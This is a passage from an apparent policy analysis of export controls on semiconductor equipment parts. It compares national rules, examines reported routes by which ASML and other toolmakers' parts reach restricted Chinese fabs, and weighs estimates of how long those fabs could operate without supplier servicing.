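A single "global" licence can also cover many shipments. It lets a company send several kinds of goods, or serve several customers, for up to a year or until the shipments reach a set value. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 such licences for the same group of destinations. Such broad coverage probably explains why the government expected the 2023 rule to generate only 20 applications a year after an initial 24, although toolmakers ship parts constantly. Some global licences name no customers. These exclude military users, and the exporter must have an approved compliance programme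 and do part of the checking itself. Customs inspects selected shipments and audits the company periodically.

Dutch control weakens once a part has left the EU. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, but the regulation restricts exports from the Netherlands and has no equivalent of the American rule on transfers inside China. Even where sanctions forbid the trade, the government struggles to measure it. In 2024 Dutch media reported that at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had reached Russia since the start of the war in Ukraine. Ministers replied, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga (beiden VVD)* (2024), that they could not confirm the number because the available data was not detailed enough. They accepted that strategic goods were still reaching Russia despite sanctions, and agreed that dealing in such parts through intermediaries was undesirable.

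### A part for a military institute

On 9 December 2025 Nieuwsuur, a current-affairs programme on Dutch public television, reported that ASML had sold a part to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. The buyer was the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned conglomerate that supplies the Chinese armed forces. According to Techzine, the institute says in its brochures that it houses China's only national laboratory for military chips.

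The evidence came from Chinese import and export records, according to GuruFocus' *ASML Stock Slips as Shock Report Flags Customer Ties to Chinese Military*. Nieuwsuur's journalists found shipments from ASML to five Chinese customers in 2024. In questions to the ministry, which NOS published, they described the institute's purchase as an unlisted item for adjusting a chipmaking machine and said unnamed experts considered it crucial to the machine's operation.

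ASML did not confirm the customers. In written answers that NOS (2025) published separately, the company said the list contained "older, generic parts and materials" that needed no licence. It added that a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, because national security is a matter for governments. The ministry also declined to discuss individual companies. It had earlier called supplies to the Chinese defence industry undesirable, but it defended leaving some parts uncontrolled even if a machine cannot run without them. It argued that controlling a part does little good when it is easy to buy elsewhere in the world.

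If the item was unlisted, the sale was lawful under Dutch export rules even though the buyer was military. Companies may in principle export unlisted goods freely. A catch-all provision in EU law can require a licence for unlisted goods with a military use, but only if the destination is under an arms embargo. The embargo must be a formal decision by the EU or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the United Nations Security Council. The EU's 1989 embargo on China doesn't count because it is a political declaration. An exporter who knows that a Chinese buyer will put an unlisted part to military use therefore has no duty to report it, although the ministry says companies often do.

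There are two exceptions. Exporters must notify the authorities if they have indications that unlisted goods could be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. The government can also impose a licence requirement on an individual transaction, but does not disclose how often it has done so. American law could have added a separate obstacle, for example if the part was American-made and the institute was on the Entity List.

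Sanne van der Lugt (2025), a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, objected in *ASML deserved better* that the report identified neither the part nor the machine it was for. Van der Lugt argued that "crucial" means little without those facts, because it could describe a cheap component of a very old tool. The criticism is fair as far as the sale's military importance goes, but the legal gap exists regardless, because the ministry itself confirmed that companies may sell unlisted parts to such buyers. Without knowing the machine, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the same sale would need a licence today. Specially designed parts for the 1980i, for example, began to need a Dutch licence in September 2024.

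The same uncertainty affects another sale on the list. In February 2024 ASML delivered a DUV scanner to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which studies highly sensitive measurement techniques with possible military uses. Only some DUV machines are subject to control, and at that date the Dutch list did not yet include even the 1980i. The journalists assumed in their questions that all DUV machines were controlled and that the ministry must therefore have licensed the sale. Techzine reported that Nieuwsuur could not establish which model the academy had received.

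The remaining customers were the chipmakers GTA Semiconductor, Si En (Qingdao) and a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC. The last two are on American sanctions lists. Dutch export law has no equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese fabs, so an American listing does not in itself create a Dutch licence requirement. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers outside the United States had earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as American controls tightened, though the finding covers all sales, not just parts.

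Some commentators responded to Nieuwsuur by suggesting broad controls on chipmaking parts. Van der Lugt replied that the Dutch government lacks the staff and expertise to vet every component of a lithography machine, and that Chinese buyers could often find the same parts on the secondary market. If so, requiring licences for ordinary parts might just move sales from ASML to dealers who keep fewer records.

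The Dutch government has not adopted broad controls. Klever's successor, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, restated the policy in June 2026 in Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026). He wrote that Dutch controls do not single out any country and that officials decide each application on its merits. He opposes the MATCH Act because it would override Dutch decisions.

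### Germany and the rest of the EU

Germany matters to the parts trade because specialist suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's scanners, are based there. Since 15 November 2025, the more precise immersion scanners have been on the EU-wide control list instead of the Dutch one (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). The Dutch government said the move did not change the scope of the controls, which implies that specially designed parts are still covered. A German company would therefore need a licence to send China a lens module made for an NXT:2000i.

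The 1970i and 1980i remain only on the Dutch list. Under the Dutch rule, an export means a shipment out of the EU, so sending a 1980i module from Eindhoven to Dresden does not count. If a German dealer then sells the module to China, the Dutch rule no longer applies directly. EU law allows one member state to enforce another's national list, but the authorities must first inform the exporter that the goods may be intended for a use that threatens public security. They are unlikely to do so unless they already know about the sale.

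### Japan

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, including machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and lithography. The rule names no target country. Exporters can use simpler procedures for about 40 friendly countries but generally need individual licences for sales to China.

Japan's list follows the model of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common export lists. Wassenaar's main chipmaking entry covers machines and components specially designed for them. A chamber part made only for a listed Tokyo Electron machine is therefore likely to need a licence, but a general-purpose valve is not. Japan has no general licence requirement for unlisted parts going to advanced fabs or Chinese toolmakers.

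Japanese law on servicing is closer to Dutch law than to American law. It controls the technology needed to use listed machines, including technical instruction given to foreigners. Unlike the American rule on "US persons", it does not restrict the repair work itself.

Japan may be stricter than the EU about military buyers. In October 2025 it widened its catch-all provision for conventional weapons. Exporters now need a licence for certain unlisted goods if they know that a buyer in a country such as China will use them to develop or make such weapons. A sale like the one to the CETC institute might need a licence, depending on the part and what the exporter knew. The rule would not usually affect a part for a fab making commercial chips, however advanced the chips are.

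### South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

These three places matter because dealers there can supply parts that ASML or an American toolmaker would need a licence to ship. Their own controls depend heavily on whether they have added to the Wassenaar list. Wassenaar's formula for a scanner's resolution multiplies the wavelength by 0.35, while the American and Dutch versions use 0.25. This gives an immersion scanner a resolution of about 50 nanometres instead of 36, which is above the 45-nanometre threshold for control. A country that has copied only the Wassenaar list therefore requires no licence under that entry for immersion scanners or parts made specially for them.

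South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and bases its export control list on the group's. It can also require licences for unlisted goods that might be used for weapons, but not simply because they would help make advanced chips. A Korean dealer selling a Korean-made seal or pump to a Chinese fab will therefore rarely need a Korean licence.

Taiwan is outside Wassenaar but models its export control list on the EU's. It also keeps a list of restricted organisations, to which it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to ship goods to either company. This requirement resembles that of the American Entity List, and it can apply to ordinary parts as well as specialised ones.

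Singapore's control list also draws on the international ones. Its law covers goods in transit and brokering as well as exports, which matters because many parts pass through Singapore on their way elsewhere. Its catch-all provision is limited to weapons of mass destruction. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls as its own law, so a sale there can breach American rules without breaching local ones, unless the dealer lies to customs or commits fraud.

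The table compares the rules for sales to China. In each row, "controlled tools" means machines on that country's own list.

| Country | Parts for controlled tools | Parts for other tools at advanced fabs | Servicing | Sales to Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence for 3B001 parts; otherwise depends on buyer and use | Licence for anything subject to the EAR | Licence for American companies working at advanced fabs, and for Americans employed by Chinese firms | Licence for listed items, but not for EAR99 items unless the buyer is listed |
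| Netherlands | Licence if specially designed; inspection tools probably excepted | Usually none | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology; none for labour | Licence only for listed machines and their specially designed parts |
| Germany | Licence if specially designed for a tool on the EU list | Usually none | As in the Netherlands, for tools on the EU list | As in the Netherlands, for tools on the EU list |
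| Japan | Licence likely if specially designed | Usually none | Licence for listed parts and technology; none for labour | No separate rule; depends on the item |
| South Korea | Licence likely if specially designed | Usually none | Depends on the parts and technology supplied | No separate rule; depends on the item |
| Taiwan | Licence likely if specially designed | Approval if the buyer is restricted, as SMIC and Huawei are | Depends on the buyer, parts and technology | Depends on the item and on whether the buyer is restricted |
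| Singapore | Licence likely if specially designed | Usually none | Depends on the parts and technology supplied | No separate rule; depends on the item |

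## How do parts reach restricted Chinese fabs through third parties?

Published reports describe five routes by which parts reach Chinese fabs and toolmakers that cannot buy them directly. Intermediaries buy parts abroad, dealers dismantle used machines, sellers auction old equipment inside China, unlisted companies may pass goods to listed affiliates, and some firms make copies. The most detailed evidence comes from three news investigations published between December 2025 and September 2026, all of which rely on unnamed sources. Together they make it likely that Chinese companies use second-hand parts from foreign scanners to improve old machines and build new ones. None quantifies the trade, and they rarely give enough detail to tell whether a particular sale broke the law.

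### Repair, upgrade and copying

Buyers want diverted parts to repair worn tools or to upgrade tools beyond their original performance. Chinese toolmakers may also build foreign parts into their own new machines, or take them apart to learn how to copy them.

These purposes require different quantities. A fab needs repair parts for as long as it runs its tools, but only one set of upgrade parts per machine. A team that wants to copy a component may need only a few samples. A control that stopped nine shipments out of ten would seriously disrupt a fab that depends on smuggled repair parts, but might hardly slow a team copying a component.

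The law also treats repairs, upgrades and the building of new tools differently. The Dutch and American control-list entries for equipment that speeds up a scanner exclude ordinary replacements, and American law has a separate provision for goods used to build chipmaking tools. In practice, repairs and upgrades overlap. If a fab replaces a worn wafer stage, the platform that carries the wafer, with a later version, it both restores and improves the scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* concludes that repairs and upgrades are difficult to tell apart, both technically and legally, particularly when someone other than the toolmaker does the work.

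Repair is the most ordinary use of spare parts, but reporters have found out least about it. All three investigations concern lithography, where fabs have less need of smuggled repair parts because ASML can still service many of its machines in China. The need should be greater for American etching and deposition tools because, as ChinaTalk points out, their makers are not allowed to service them at advanced Chinese fabs. Those fabs have kept producing since the American restrictions began in 2022, so they must still be getting parts for these tools. The parts could be diverted, but they could also come from stockpiles, Chinese manufacturers or licensed imports. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS kept granting licences for equipment sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List in 2020.

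### Better parts for older scanners

On 19 December 2025, Eleanor Olcott reported in the Financial Times that Chinese fabs making smartphone and AI chips had improved their ASML immersion scanners, notably the NXT:1980i, with parts from the secondary market. According to the extract in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the parts included an upgraded wafer stage, and lenses and sensors that help align one chip layer with the next. Several sources told the newspaper that the fabs had bought components abroad and shipped them to China, where outside engineers fitted them, according to Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that some of these engineers are former lithography specialists.

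Alignment is especially important to fabs that have no EUV scanners. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. An immersion scanner has to expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times, and every exposure must line up with the earlier ones. Small errors add up and ruin chips. A better stage positions the wafer more accurately and reduces vibration and thermal drift, so the fab gets more working chips from the same machine.

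According to Fudzilla, ASML is allowed to maintain the scanners but not to improve their overlay. ASML told the Financial Times that it complies with the law and does not support upgrades beyond the legal limits. Upgrading a scanner requires suitable software for repeated exposures as well as hardware. BIS restricted some of that software in December 2024, but Fedasiuk and Torres cite reports that Chinese engineers have continued to write their own.

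SMIC and Huawei both run 7-nanometre lines on older ASML scanners, but the report leaves unclear whether both obtained the full set of components. Nobody has published the number of scanners involved, the improvement in overlay or the number of extra chips. The word "lenses" is also ambiguous. The small optics in an alignment sensor are a much more plausible purchase for an independent repairer than a scanner's main projection lens, which is large and extremely hard to replace.

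TechInsights, which analyses chips by taking them apart, said in the same month that Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor used China's most advanced manufacturing process so far. Upgraded scanners could have contributed to that progress, but so could better process engineering or newer machines. China's latest production lines already use ASML's 2050i and 2100i scanners, which have improved stages. ASML shipped many of these scanners before Dutch restrictions stopped it.

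Whether an upgrade broke the law depends on where each part came from and which scanner it was made for. A dealer would need a Dutch licence to ship a 2050i stage from the Netherlands, and would probably need an American one to ship it from Singapore, because the foreign direct product rule covers parts for the most precise scanners going to any buyer in China. This assumes that the stage contains a chip, as almost any motorised stage does. A stage taken from another 1980i would also need a Dutch licence to leave the Netherlands, but whether it needed an American one would depend on the buyer, the seller and the part's disputed classification. The Financial Times's sources described purchases abroad without identifying the sellers, the countries or the models the parts came from.

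### Old ASML parts in the Shenzhen prototype

A day earlier, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) had reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV scanner in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype, finished in early 2025, generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project said the team could build it because parts from older ASML machines were available on secondary markets.

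According to these two people, the project salvages components from older ASML machines and also obtains parts from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets. Networks of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

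The project studies parts as well as using them. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. A camera at each desk records the work, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus. The recordings would give engineers assembly instructions that the original maker never supplied.

However, Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' knowledge, so parts alone would not have been enough. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that physical access can speed up learning about individual components and subsystems, and can reveal some of a machine's overall design. But access doesn't teach a copyist how to make thousands of interdependent processes work together,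 or provide the supplier relationships and maintenance skills that ASML has built up over decades.

Optics are harder to salvage for EUV scanners than for DUV scanners. The EUV prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team has struggled to obtain optical systems like those of Zeiss. An EUV scanner focuses light with mirrors that take months to make. ASML says it has never sold an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, so there is no local stock of old EUV machines to take mirrors from. China does have hundreds of DUV scanners, and their lenses can be reused in other DUV machines.

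It is unclear which parts the team salvaged or from which machines. Reuters reported that the graduates were working on components from EUV scanners, but it did not say how those components had entered China. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed a complete EUV scanner might be operating in China, but the government published no evidence. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV scanner to China, nor any component or module specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

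ASML's denial and Reuters' account could both be true, because a part could have come from a supplier or from a customer in another country. ASML also argued that nobody could secretly move a 180-tonne machine the size of a school bus that needs constant servicing. That argument is persuasive for a whole scanner but does not apply to a sensor or a circuit board.

Some scepticism about the prototype is reasonable. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the Chinese government has often overstated its progress in chipmaking equipment. That warning applies less strongly here because the government had kept this project secret. Still, the claim that old ASML parts made the prototype possible rests on two people's accounts, and no outsider has inspected the machine.

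The export rules differ from part to part. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which puts an EUV scanner far below the 45-nanometre control threshold, even under the looser Wassenaar formula. A part specially designed for an EUV scanner would probably need an export licence to leave South Korea or Taiwan, which both have EUV scanners, as well as the Netherlands. Parts for old DUV scanners that work without water can legally leave the Netherlands, though American law may still restrict sales to Chinese toolmakers.

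Reuters describes Huawei as coordinating a network of firms and institutes involved in the project. If Huawei is a party to a purchase, even a fairly ordinary foreign-made part may need an American licence under the broader rule that BIS wrote for the company.

### Zeiss lenses in a Chinese scanner

The third investigation concerns a DUV scanner that is closer to commercial use. In September 2026, Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu reported in the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai toolmaker, was using Zeiss projection lenses. SMIC and Huawei are testing its scanner. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

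Both statements can be true if the lenses came from ASML scanners or from ASML's stock of spares. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that such lenses could be obtained on China's secondary market. That could explain where the lenses came from, but the newspaper did not trace any lens to a dismantled scanner, name a seller or establish whether Yuliangsheng had bought the lenses itself. TNW noted that nobody in the report had alleged anything unlawful.

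It is also uncertain how many of the scanners contain Zeiss lenses. Yuliangsheng is developing several prototypes, and only some of them depend on foreign components, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The company expected to make 12 machines by the end of 2026. Each scanner has a single projection lens, so if all 12 had Zeiss lenses, the company would need about a dozen dismantled scanners or loose spares. That is feasible for a small first batch but would be a poor basis for mass production, since every machine built this way would use up a lens that could have kept an ASML scanner running.

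Huawei appears to recognise the problem. Its investment arm, Habo, and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a Chinese maker of precision optics, with the second fund taking a 37% stake in 2023 for about $15 million. Fujian Zhiqi's former parent, Castech, has named both ASML and Huawei as customers, so a company that has supplied ASML has produced a possible rival to ASML's lens maker. Light sources are the other main weakness, and Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* reports that Habo has also invested in Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese laser maker.

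Yuliangsheng came out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. According to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a state-owned company called Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and shares its Shanghai address. A foreign supplier checking a customer against the Entity List would therefore need to know which of these companies was the real buyer.

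If a Chinese fab lawfully imported an ASML scanner and later sold its lens inside China, Dutch and German export law would not cover the sale. The American rule on supplies to Chinese toolmakers might cover it, depending on which scanner the lens was made for and whether the lens assembly contains electronics derived from American technology. The reported facts fit a lawful sale, a sale through a gap in the rules or a violation.

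### How good is the evidence for each route?

The table grades the evidence that each route supplies restricted fabs or toolmakers. "Good" means documents support it, "fair" means several unnamed people described it to reporters, and "weak" means commentators assert or infer it without a published case.

| Route | Evidence | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries buy parts abroad | Fair | Illegal without a licence for many specialised or American parts; a gap for some others |
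| Dealers or toolmakers dismantle used machines | Fair | Often lawful for old machines; depends on part, buyer and use for newer ones |
| Sellers auction equipment inside China | Good that auctions take place; weak on who buys | Outside Dutch law; may need an American licence |
| Unlisted affiliates pass parts to listed fabs | Weak | Illegal without a licence if the part is subject to the EAR; the earlier sale to the affiliate is often lawful |
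| Firms make copies from leaked designs | Weak | Usually outside export law if made and sold in China; may breach patent or trade-secret law |

The Financial Times and Reuters independently described the use of intermediaries abroad, in connection with different projects. The Financial Times's sources described fabs buying components abroad, and Reuters' sources described companies that mask the buyer. Neither news organisation named an intermediary, though American prosecutors have documented similar methods in other cases. The accounts by Fudzilla, Tom's Hardware, TNW and Techzine all draw on the Financial Times, so they add no independent confirmation.

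When a part is sold through an intermediary, the dealer who ships it may not know where it will end up. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains that many American licence requirements depend on what the exporter knows. A dealer who sees no warning signs and honestly believes that a circuit board is going to an older, unlisted fab may therefore do nothing wrong, while the intermediary who knows the real buyer breaks the law.

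Buyers could in theory use intermediaries to import a whole scanner piece by piece. Fedasiuk and Torres call this a real risk but point out that assembling a lithography machine from parts is much harder and slower than buying a complete one. Nobody has reported a scanner imported this way going into production at a Chinese fab.

**Dismantled machines.** Reuters' sources said that parts for the Shenzhen prototype were salvaged from older ASML machines, and Tom's Hardware reported that some of the parts fabs used for upgrades came from tools dismantled outside China. Breaking up a machine is legal in itself, and it can change how the law treats the goods. For instance, an American-made etcher may be on the control list while the general-purpose pump inside it is EAR99.

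**Auctions inside China** are the only route that reporters checked against public documents. Reuters reviewed listings on Alibaba Auction, an online platform, and found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Its sources said international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. The listings show that machines are sold openly, but Reuters did not report the buyers, the models or whether any machines went to the prototype project.

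Auctions are ordinary commerce, and an old scanner may well go to a factory that makes simple chips. If the scanner is subject to the EAR, whether the seller needs a licence may depend on who wins the auction.

**Affiliates.** Evidence that unlisted companies buy equipment on behalf of restricted ones is stronger for whole tools than for parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP examined sales data from the five large toolmakers and found that Lam Research may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted customers to newer "substitute entities". BIS restricted these firms only later, possibly in December 2024. The committee called the Chinese practice of buying through such firms "entity obfuscation". It did not look for illegal conduct or accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

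In this pattern, the substitute company can buy the tool, keep it and make chips for the same eventual customer, so no one has to move a part secretly between fabs. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise accused Chinese companies of evading American sanctions and drew attention to Huawei's network of fabs. While the affiliates rule stays suspended, such companies' purchases of parts for older production lines can be lawful.

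Moving the part on to a listed fab, however, requires a licence if the part is subject to the EAR, even when both fabs belong to the same group. CNAS states that barred fabs can obtain equipment illegally from companies outside the controls, but gives no example. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, complained in a letter that a bridge for moving wafers connects two SMIC fabs subject to different restrictions. Parts could also be carried across the bridge, but its existence doesn't prove that anyone has done so, and BIS can treat connected buildings as a single advanced facility.

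**Copies.** ChinaTalk claims that vendors are working from leaked designs but doesn't name a vendor, part or customer. The Shenzhen team's work is better evidence that copying is under way, but it involves taking parts apart rather than using stolen drawings. This difference affects liability, because taking apart a lawfully owned component is often legal, whereas sending a stolen drawing to China may be an export violation if it contains controlled technology.

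In 2019 ASML won an $845 million civil judgment over stolen secrets against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters. The case shows that ASML's technical secrets have leaked and that a court victory may not stop their use, but not that anyone used them to make spare parts.

### How large is the trade?

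None of the investigations or policy reports estimates how many parts reach restricted fabs through third parties, or what those parts are worth. The House committee calculated that Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024, 39% of those companies' worldwide revenue. But this figure covers only direct sales, so it excludes what dealers, auctioneers and copyists earned.

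Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China has several hundred immersion scanners and believe that most of those bought in 2024 belong to the 1980i family. Upgrading even a tenth of these scanners would take dozens of stages and sets of sensors. A dozen lenses for Yuliangsheng would be a much smaller trade, and a few samples for the Shenzhen laboratory would be smaller still. Repair parts for etching and deposition tools could easily outnumber all of these, because those tools continually wear out components, but no one has published a count.

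## How long could Chinese fabs run without the original suppliers?

Estimates of how long Chinese fabs could keep their immersion scanners running without ASML range from less than a year to indefinitely, and none includes published failure rates. American toolmakers stopped supporting their etching and deposition tools at advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, and those fabs are still making chips, but scanners would be harder to sustain. If every original supplier left, the fabs would most likely lose machines and precision gradually over several years, and the scanners' lasers would probably be among the first parts to run short.

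### The competing estimates

McGuire testified in November 2025 that China probably could not keep operating its DUV scanners without ASML's servicing, but he gave no timescale. According to ChinaTalk, some experts expect that the tools ASML and Tokyo Electron now service at advanced fabs would become permanently inoperable within a year without that servicing. ChinaTalk does not name these experts or explain how they arrived at that estimate.

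How long the fabs could run might be estimated from the maintenance schedule. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out at the fab. If only ASML could do this work, every immersion scanner in China would miss a service within about half a year of a cutoff. But a scanner might keep running after a missed service, and Fedasiuk and Torres do not estimate for how long. They argue only that the fleet could run indefinitely if servicing continues.

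A lithography specialist writing under the pseudonym Lithos Graphien expected the machines to last longer. The specialist's ChinaTalk article, *Lithography*, responded to the 2024 report that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for some spare parts expire. It describes immersion scanners as reliable machines that can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. It predicted that the affected scanners would keep working well into 2025 and perhaps beyond, but that each would eventually become useless without parts. It is unclear whether the licences ever lapsed, so the forecast has not been tested.

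ChinaTalk thinks fabs would not suddenly stop. They could hire the toolmakers' local engineers at higher salaries, so replacing parts would be harder than finding people to fit them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made a similar argument at an event in November 2026. According to *光刻机巨头*, a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), he guaranteed that if ASML left, someone else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs using their tools had kept running without the makers' support.

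Fouquet knows the machines better than anyone else quoted here, but he has a commercial reason to argue that a servicing ban would fail, since ASML would lose the revenue. Fabs could also keep running, as he claims, but make fewer good chips. A scanner whose alignment has drifted may still print chips for household appliances when it can no longer print 7-nanometre ones. The estimates therefore conflict less than they appear to, because a fab could lose much of its advanced production within a year or two and still have most of its scanners running.

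### What happened when American toolmakers left

The closest thing to a test of a cutoff began in October 2022, when the United States restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. McGuire says all American companies stopped on-site and remote maintenance at those fabs. Fortune (2024) reports that Applied Materials and Lam Research were among the suppliers that began withdrawing staff. ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines.

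Advanced production continued. Fortune reported that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, bought before the ban, to make the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The phone went on sale in August 2023, ten months after the American engineers began to leave. Since a wafer can spend up to six months in a fab, SMIC was probably still starting new wafers for the phone after they had gone. McGuire told Congress that over a longer period SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre line, had kept operating, added capacity and improved its yields (the share of chips that work).

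No published account identifies an American tool that stopped for lack of parts, or one that a fab dismantled to repair another, so it is hard to tell how the fabs kept running. They may have had large stocks of parts, bought parts from dealers, or stopped using some of the American machines. Executives told Nikkei that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC had replaced foreign tools for etching, deposition, measurement and polishing with Chinese ones. A fab that replaces a broken American etcher with a Chinese one can keep producing chips, so continued output does not show that the American machines could have kept working without their makers' support.

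Quality may also fall somewhat. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that SMIC's 7-nanometre process produces around twice as many defects per unit of area as TSMC's 5- and 6-nanometre processes. SMIC's repeated exposures would cause extra defects even if its etchers were in perfect condition, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of losing American support.

The 2022 withdrawal is a poor guide to what would happen if ASML left. When Lam Research withdrew, fabs could turn to Tokyo Electron or a Chinese toolmaker. McGuire attributes much of SMIC South's progress to continuing support from companies in allied countries. Only ASML, Nikon and Canon have an established lithography machine business, and all three are in countries that the United States wants to bring into its controls. A cutoff that included the Dutch and Japanese companies would remove the support the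 fabs relied on after 2022.

### What the three-year stockpile covers

In September 2026, a figure of three years began to circulate as a measure of how well Chinese chipmakers had prepared for a cutoff. TNW, in its account of the Financial Times investigation into Huawei's lithography suppliers, wrote that CXMT and YMTC had reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. The figure covers whole machines, not spare parts, and does not include SMIC or Huawei.

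A fab could have every scanner it needs for new production lines and still run out of lasers for its old ones. Stockpiled scanners would help, because each contains a complete set of parts, including a lens and wafer stages that dealers may rarely have for sale. But dismantling one would yield only a single set, and the company would lose a machine it had planned to use for expansion.

There is much less evidence about ordinary spares. TrendForce expects that Chinese fabs may build up stocks in case the pending US MATCH Act cuts off servicing. Lithos Graphien predicted a similar rush in the last four months of 2024. Neither reports what fabs bought.

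Lithos Graphien says that most spares fit both the scanners that ASML may sell to China and the ones it may not, so a fab could stockpile parts for a restricted scanner by ordering them for a permitted one. The article also says that ASML has a record of every tool and that the factory monitors them, which would make a large diversion easier to notice while ASML is still present. If ASML withdrew, it would lose much of its ability to monitor the tools.

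### Which parts could China replace?

The light source is the most worrying part for a Chinese fab because it needs frequent replacement and has few suppliers. The laser's chamber, where the light is produced, wears out as the laser fires, and Cymer and Gigaphoton dominate the market for replacements. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether the MATCH Act would stop these two companies from supplying lasers to fabs that ASML could no longer serve. If it did, the main Chinese alternative would be Beijing RSLaser. According to TNW, RSLaser has supplied light sources for older machines made by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), and Chinese media say the two companies are developing a light source for a 28-nanometre scanner.

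That is some way from replacing the laser in an ASML immersion scanner. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source was easy but making one run stably at such high power was difficult. A replacement would also have to communicate with ASML's control software and match the original's pulses closely enough for the scanner to deliver the right dose of light. No one has reported an RSLaser unit working in an ASML immersion scanner at a production fab.

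Projection lenses are even harder to make, but fabs need them far less often. Powers (2023) reports that about 95% of ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, some 1,800 machines, are still in use, although the model dates from the early 1990s. This suggests that optics need not limit a scanner's life for many years, but those scanners have had ASML's support and some refurbished parts, so they do not show how an immersion scanner would age without either. If a lens failed, a Chinese fab would have to take one from another scanner, because Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which Huawei has backed, is not known to have produced an equivalent.

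Wafer stages fall between the two. Some Chinese fabs have reportedly already fitted second-hand stages to their ASML scanners. But a Chinese columnist cited by Asia Times warned against removing a stage without factory calibration, because an immersion scanner moves two of them under the lens with sub-nanometre accuracy while processing about 330 wafers an hour. The fabs that upgraded their scanners must have found some way to recalibrate them, but nobody has published how well the machines performed afterwards. According to TrendForce, Chinese companies make most of the components in Yuliangsheng's scanner. These may include stages, but they would not necessarily fit an ASML scanner.

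Etching and deposition tools depend on a different set of parts. The hardest to replace is probably the electrostatic chuck, which uses electric charge to hold the wafer flat and helps control its temperature. It has to match the chamber closely, and plasma gradually wears it out. Radio-frequency generators are easier to swap, although a new one may need adjustment before it produces the same plasma. Vacuum pumps are easier still, as are many valves, provided they resist the gases in the tool. A fab cut off by American suppliers could buy many of these from Japan or Europe.

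Whether it could buy them from China is less certain. The best recent figures count complete machines. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated Chinese companies' share of the world market for each type of tool in 2025:

| Type of tool | Chinese share of world market, 2025 |
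|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical polishing | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

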